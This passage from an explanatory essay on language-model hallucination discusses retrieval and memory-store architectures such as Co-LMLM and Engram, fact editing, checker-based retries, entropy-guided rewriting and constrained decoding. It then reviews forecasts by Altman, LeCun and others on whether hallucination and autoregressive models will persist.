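Retrieved passages helped more on TriviaQA and T-REx, the built-in store helped more on PopQA and SimpleQA, and using both did best on all four. Moving facts out of the weights didn't noticeably harm other abilities, since the ordinary model scored 55.0% on general language tests and Co-LMLM scored 55.1%. SimpleQAVerified is meant to measure what models remember, but Co-LMLM looked the answers up. It scored 21.7%, higher than the public leaderboard's score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model.

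Feldman and colleagues also examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to PopQA questions, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of these, the search returned the wrong fact. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, while the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. This error was partly due to the question's ambiguity, since at least five books have that title. In another 12, the model never looked up the fact it needed. When asked for the screenwriter of the film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, genre and director, but not the screenwriter. In the remaining case, the model had the right fact but didn't use it.

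Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 PopQA answers but made 63 correct ones wrong. When no entry in the store is similar enough, Co-LMLM generates text from its weights, which contain few facts, so it can still invent details such as a birthday. Developers could train it to abstain instead.

A readable store also makes facts easy to delete. Both groups tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors, by deleting the entries covering 5% of the questions. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting answers about the deleted authors from those of a model that had never learned about them. Deletion left answers about the other authors largely unaffected, whereas a method that retrains the weights to remove facts made those answers worse. Deletion may not remove everything, however. Co-LMLM still completed a third of the T-REx statements with its store turned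 off, and Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

### Engram and editing its memory

DeepSeek's Engram builds the memory store into the network and fills it with learned vectors instead of readable text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) illustrate its purpose in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". An ordinary network needs about six layers to combine these words into a representation of the person. At each position, Engram uses the last two and last three tokens to look up rows in a large table, so it can fetch a vector for a familiar phrase as early as the second layer.

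The phrase may be irrelevant or mean something else in context, so the network controls how much of the vector it uses:

$$\text{memory added} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v$$

Here *h* is the current hidden state, *k* and *v* come from the fetched vector, and *d* is the length of *h*. The function σ turns the match between *h* and *k* into a number between 0 and 1. A poor match gives a number near 0, so the memory has little effect.

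Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, the same training data and the same computation per token. One had 5.7 billion of its parameters in an Engram table. It scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 48.8% for the other model, and 19.4% on PopQA, compared with 19.2%. The gain was larger on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, where it scored 55.9%, compared with 50.9%.

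With Engram switched off, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. This suggests that the table held much of the model's factual knowledge, although the drop could be exaggerated because the network had never trained without it. In the matched comparison, however, storing facts in the table barely increased the number the model could recall.

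DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released autoregressive model that uses the design, with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in Engram. Before post-training, the model scored 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified. DeepSeek's earlier V4-Flash scored 30.1% with 284 billion parameters, and V4-Pro scored 55.2% with 1.6 trillion. The scores rise with the size of the main network, and DeepSeek also changed the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate Engram's contribution.

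Correcting a fact in such a table is harder than editing a database entry, because each row belongs to a phrase that many facts may share. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first finds the change in the memory vector that makes the model predict the new fact. It then divides this change among the rows that several wordings of the fact use, penalizing changes to common rows more heavily.

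Suppose a person called Alex changes jobs, and the memory must move by 1 in some direction. Two rows contribute, one for the common phrase "of Alex" and one for the rarer "employer of Alex". With penalties of 0.4 and 0.1, the method chooses the changes *u*₁ and *u*₂ that minimise

$$(u_1 + u_2 - 1)^2 + 0.4\,u_1^2 + 0.1\,u_2^2$$

The solution is *u*₁ = 0.19 and *u*₂ = 0.74. Together they achieve 93% of the intended change, and the rarer row accounts for four times as much of it as the other row. Other statements about Alex are therefore less likely to change.

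Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar memory. The edited model favoured the new fact on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of reworded ones, while its score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. MoEEdit, which changes the ordinary weights, did about as well on the edited prompts but reached only 67.1% on reworded ones, and the score on unrelated facts fell to 63.5%.

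Half of the failures on reworded prompts came from the roughly 2% of those prompts that used none of the rows edited for the fact. Adding more wordings when making the edit should therefore reduce these failures. But the edits replaced true facts with false ones, as the benchmark requires, which shows that an editable memory makes it easier to add errors to a model as well as to correct them.

### Checking and trying again

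Having a model try again whenever a checker rejects its answer helps less if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

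The table assumes that the checker accepts every right answer:

| Chance that one attempt is right | No wrong answers accepted | 1% of wrong answers accepted | 10% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers is almost as good as a perfect one on the easier problem but nearly useless on the harder one. On the harder problem, the model produces 999 wrong answers for every right one, and the checker accepts about ten of them. If 3,000 attempts at the harder problem were independent, they would have a 95% chance of including a right answer, which a perfect checker would find. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may make the same mistake every time.

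Mathematical proofs come closest to having a perfect checker, because Lean and similar programs accept a proof only if every step is valid. Nobody has to know the proof in advance, so the method also works on unsolved problems. The main remaining risk is an incorrect translation of the problem into Lean's language, because the program will then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Logical Intelligence's Aleph has a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, which shows how well a language model can work with a proof checker. The checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so errors need not accumulate as LeCun's formula predicts. But Aleph also uses other tools, so its score doesn't measure how well left-to-right generation proposes steps. Researchers could test that by giving an autoregressive model and a diffusion model the same checker and comparing how many attempts each needs.

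Most questions have weaker checkers. Tests of a computer program try only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. To catch an invented birthday, the model might have to act as its own checker. If it finds every date equally plausible, *a* equals *b*, and the formula gives *p*, or 1 in 365, however many times it tries. A database containing the date could check the answer, but then the system could look the date up instead. Checking an isolated fact requires the same information as finding it, whereas a proof is usually much easier to check than to find.

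### Erasing uncertain steps

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, tried to train models to recover from errors without an outside checker. In their method, the model writes its solution to a mathematics problem in segments, and the system measures its uncertainty about each token by the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and ln 365, or about 5.9, when it considers 365 options equally likely. The system scores each segment by combining its average entropy with measures of sudden changes and peaks in entropy. If the score is unusually high compared with other attempts at the same problem, the system erases the segment and the model rewrites it from the same point. After a set number of erasures, the system keeps the next version whatever its score.

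With up to five erasures per segment, Qwen3-8B solved AIME 2025 problems in 44.8% of attempts, compared with 41.4% for the best of four other reinforcement learning methods. On AIME 2026 the lead was only 51.3% to 50.8%, which is negligible for a competition with 30 problems. Allowing five erasures instead of one raised the score on AIME 2024 from 54.3% to 57.5%, though more erasures require more computation. Dividing the same total length into sixteen short segments instead of two long ones also raised the AIME 2024 score, from 54.3% to 58.3%, perhaps because erasing a long segment discards more good work.

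The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts didn't rise consistently. The method may therefore mainly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Wang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of error. A model can be confident about a common misconception, so the system would keep it. A birthday the model doesn't know should produce high uncertainty, but each rewrite would be another guess, and the system would eventually keep one of these guesses.

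### Forcing the right format

Some requirements are simple enough to enforce at every token. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. If a date must be in day-month form, the first digit can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and after a 3 the next can only be 0 or 1. As long as the model finishes before reaching its length limit, the output will have the right form. For such requirements, an autoregressive model can provide the kind of guarantee that LeCun asks for.

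The guarantee covers only what the program can check, and enforcing it can make answers less factual. Suppose a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know. It gives a 40% probability to "I", the start of "I don't know", and 30%, 20% and 10% to the digits 0, 1 and 2. The date format rules out "I", so the digits' probabilities rise to 50%, 33% and 17%. The model then always gives a correctly formatted date, including the 40% of the time when it would have abstained. Developers can avoid this by making "unknown" a valid answer, but the model still has to choose it when it doesn't know the date.

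## Forecasts and how they have fared

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected people to stop talking about hallucination by about mid-2025, but they didn't. LeCun, on the other side of this argument, said the same year that he expected people to abandon autoregressive models by 2028. That deadline is about 17 months away, and there is little sign of people abandoning them.

### Predictions that hallucination would soon be solved

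In Delhi in June 2023, Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses language models to invent recipes, asked Altman about hallucinated ingredients. Altman predicted that OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and said that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*).

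The deadline for the prediction therefore fell between December 2024 and June 2025. The prediction's last part was wrong. On 4 June 2025, an Axios newsletter led with *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), which argued that AI companies could do more about hallucination but were putting speed and scale first. In September 2025, OpenAI published its own article on why language models hallucinate.

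Altman's forecast of a "much, much better place" is harder to score because he didn't say how much better. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini, released two months before the later deadline, gave almost three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini, released two months after that deadline. By that measure the improvement was large but slightly late, and it came from the newer model guessing less often rather than from greater knowledge.

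Others set shorter deadlines. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, told The Jakarta Post (2025) that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet him "any amount of money that hallucinations would go away in three months", then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (Fortune, 2024) reported a forecast that a former Google researcher made in April 2024. "Solvable" is much weaker than "solved", since Kalai and colleagues' database program already avoids hallucination.

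Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a vaguer forecast in *Agents of action*, writing that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" in 2025. This is hard to score. For example, the newer of the same two OpenAI models gave far fewer wrong answers, but also slightly fewer right ones.

Some forecasts had no deadline. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that hallucination "isn't fixable". A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, turned this remark into a question with a deadline, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* In November 2025, traders put the chance of a fix at 8%. The user had promised to judge whether the problem was fixed, but hadn't said what error rate would count as fixed.

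Two executives whom O'Brien quoted have done better so far. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said there would always be "some rate" of inaccurate predictions. Shane Orlick, president of the marketing-software company Jasper, doubted that models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep improving. Both forecasts fit the results from late 2026, when even Gemini 4 Argon gave some false answers. They were safe forecasts, since neither executive specified an error rate or a timeframe.

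### LeCun's five years

According to a listener's notes on the site bitdribble, LeCun said in a talk at Northeastern University in May 2023 that "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use" autoregressive LLMs. *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, the university's account in Northeastern Global News, confirms the talk but doesn't include that sentence. It quotes a vaguer forecast, that the approach is "doomed to failure in the long-run".

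LeCun reasoned that a system meant to hold all human knowledge would need millions of volunteers to fine-tune it for every question people might ask. This is a reasonable objection to a chatbot that tries to answer everything, but it has less force against one that abstains, because it doesn't need training on the answer to every question.

LeCun repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, *Debating Technology*, he gives LLMs a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and says that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". His next words are unclear in the transcript, but AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) gives them as "at least not as the central component of an AI system". Later in the session he said, without this qualification, that LLMs are "not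 going to be with us five years from now".

In the 20 months from May 2023 to January 2025, the five-year outer deadline also moved back by 20 months, from May 2028 to January 2030. LeCun also made the timing of the replacement conditional, saying that new systems with some common sense would arrive in three to five years "if the plan that we're working on succeeds".

LeCun's forecasts from 2026 are mostly about human-level intelligence. At Davos that January, according to Fortune (2026), he called world models "the next AI revolution" and said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. (Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put human-level AI five to ten years away.) In the April lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that the industry was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS". He set no deadline for LLMs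 in these statements, and they don't concern factuality, since a chatbot could get every fact right without being as intelligent as a person. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July his position was that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, which is compatible with people continuing to use them.

In a podcast interview in May 2026, LeCun made a new prediction that the industry will recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. An automatic summary of the interview, Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, gives a narrower version, in which the companies that change their minds are those that need AI for robots and other real-world data. This version could easily come true without any change to chatbots.

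According to the summary, LeCun also expects a general method for training hierarchical world models within a year, and demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and health care within 12 to 18 months. These forecasts fall due between May and November 2027. H-JEPA, published in October 2026, is a real step towards the general method, but its developers have not yet tested the plans it produces on a physical robot.

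The original forecast will probably fail. As far as outsiders can tell, the leading chatbots and coding agents are still autoregressive, and agents built on autoregressive models now finish tasks that take people a week. Google recommends its diffusion model for speed, not quality. The largest language model in the energy-based trials had about a billion parameters. For LeCun to be right, a replacement would have to match autoregressive models in knowledge, coding and tool use, and nearly everyone would have to switch to it by May 2028. The version with the "central component" qualification is more likely to come true because it requires less and runs until January 2030.

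### AMI Labs' timetable

LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, might supply a replacement. In December 2025, Smith reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (2025) that the company was seeking €500 million (about $586 million). In March 2026, the company announced in *Official launch* (2026) that it had raised $1.03 billion.

AMI has been much less clear about when it will release anything. FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product...* collects what LeCun, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun and press reports have said:

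| Date in 2026 | Statement | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| January | LeBrun: "about one year to get the first things we can use in the product" | January 2027 |
| March | LeCun: first models will come out "quickly", with work starting with partners such as Toyota and Samsung | None |
| April | Press report: a product to sell in "maybe five years" | 2031 |
| July | AMI will refine its model for the rest of the year, then hopes to use it in industry | 2027 |
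| October | LeCun: the first product is coming "soon", and "some open models may be involved" | None |

These statements cover a component inside a partner's software, a free research model and a finished product, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nabla, the health-care company that LeBrun founded, gets first access to AMI's models. According to Smith, this should let Nabla develop systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. Certification would be better evidence of reliability than a product launch, because the decision wouldn't be up to AMI or Nabla.

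As of 25 November 2026, AMI had no public product, hosted model or API. AMI-affiliated researchers had published papers and code, including H-JEPA, and the company had signed non-binding agreements with the technology group G42. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

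FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the median date for AMI's first public release at March 2028. It gives a 10% chance of a release by June 2027, 25% by October 2027, 75% by February 2029 and 90% by June 2030. Its forecaster started from AMI's dated statements and actions and weighed reasons for an early release against reasons for a late one. For example, LeCun's old laboratory at Meta regularly published models alongside its papers, but AMI's early applications are private deals with partners. The forecaster then adjusted the date to fit the answers to related questions. The percentages therefore seem to be careful judgements rather than the output of a statistical model.

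FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* also gives a 21% chance that a world model released by AMI will beat the leading LLMs on a benchmark before 2028. Beating only other world models would not count. The benchmark must be widely recognised, or someone independent must verify the result.

Even so, 21% seems high. FutureSearch gives AMI about a 40% chance of releasing anything publicly before 2028. If a win requires such a release, AMI would have to win in about half the cases where it releases something in time (0.21/0.40). The two figures are easier to reconcile if a downloadable research model, which wouldn't count as a product, is enough for the benchmark question. The forecaster admits to believing in LLMs and ranked AMI last among similar start-ups, but that bias would have made the figure too low.

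Most of the 21% comes from tasks where LLMs are weak, such as planning from video and physical reasoning. If a world model outperformed LLMs on those tasks, that would be good for robotics, but it wouldn't show that the model states fewer falsehoods. According to Built In, AMI isn't aiming to compete with chatbot makers.

### What a forecast can settle

A forecast is useful evidence about architecture only if the competing explanations predict different outcomes. Altman's failed forecast is weak evidence because LeCun and Kalai and colleagues would all have expected chatbots to keep inventing facts. Suppose someone thinks most hallucination is equally likely to come from generation order or from training and grading. If the chance that hallucination would still be a problem in mid-2025 was 95% under the first explanation and 90% under the second, seeing it persist should raise the probability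 of the first only from 50% to 51%.

LeCun's forecast has a similar weakness because it is about which models people will use. If everyone still uses autoregressive models in 2028, that might be because they are cheap and familiar. If everyone has switched to diffusion models because they are faster, LeCun will have been right about usage, but chatbots might be no more factual. Technical and commercial forecasts can also differ greatly in accuracy. For example, in *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judges his predictions about the limits of generative AI largely on target, but says he was "flat out wrong about investors".

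Several forecasters also had something to gain. Altman was promoting ChatGPT, although he told the same Delhi audience that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth". LeCun now has a company to promote, but in May 2023 he worked for Meta, which was developing its own LLMs. The listener at Northeastern suspected a different motive, that Meta would benefit if free models undercut OpenAI and Google. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to want terms that the forecaster can't reinterpret later.

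The term "autoregressive" does not clearly separate current language models from the proposed alternatives. World Labs, a world-model company, calls its newest model a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" in *Atlas* (2026). LeCun's own proposed world model is also partly autoregressive, as is DiffusionGemma, which writes its blocks from left to right. According to FutureSearch, LeBrun describes world models as complementary to LLMs, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that nobody will use LLMs.

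Suppose the most popular assistant in 2028 uses a world model to plan, an autoregressive model to write and a checker to reject unsupported claims. LeCun could say that the LLM was no longer the central component. OpenAI could reply that an autoregressive model still wrote every word. If the checker made false statements rare, both could also claim to have been right about hallucination. LeCun's narrow definition of a "pure LLM" excludes systems that search, so by that definition people may have begun to abandon pure LLMs years ago.

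A more decisive forecast would name a test and a comparison as well as a date. For example, LeCun could predict that by May 2028 a model that doesn't write from left to right will give fewer false answers on AA-Omniscience than any autoregressive model of equal accuracy.
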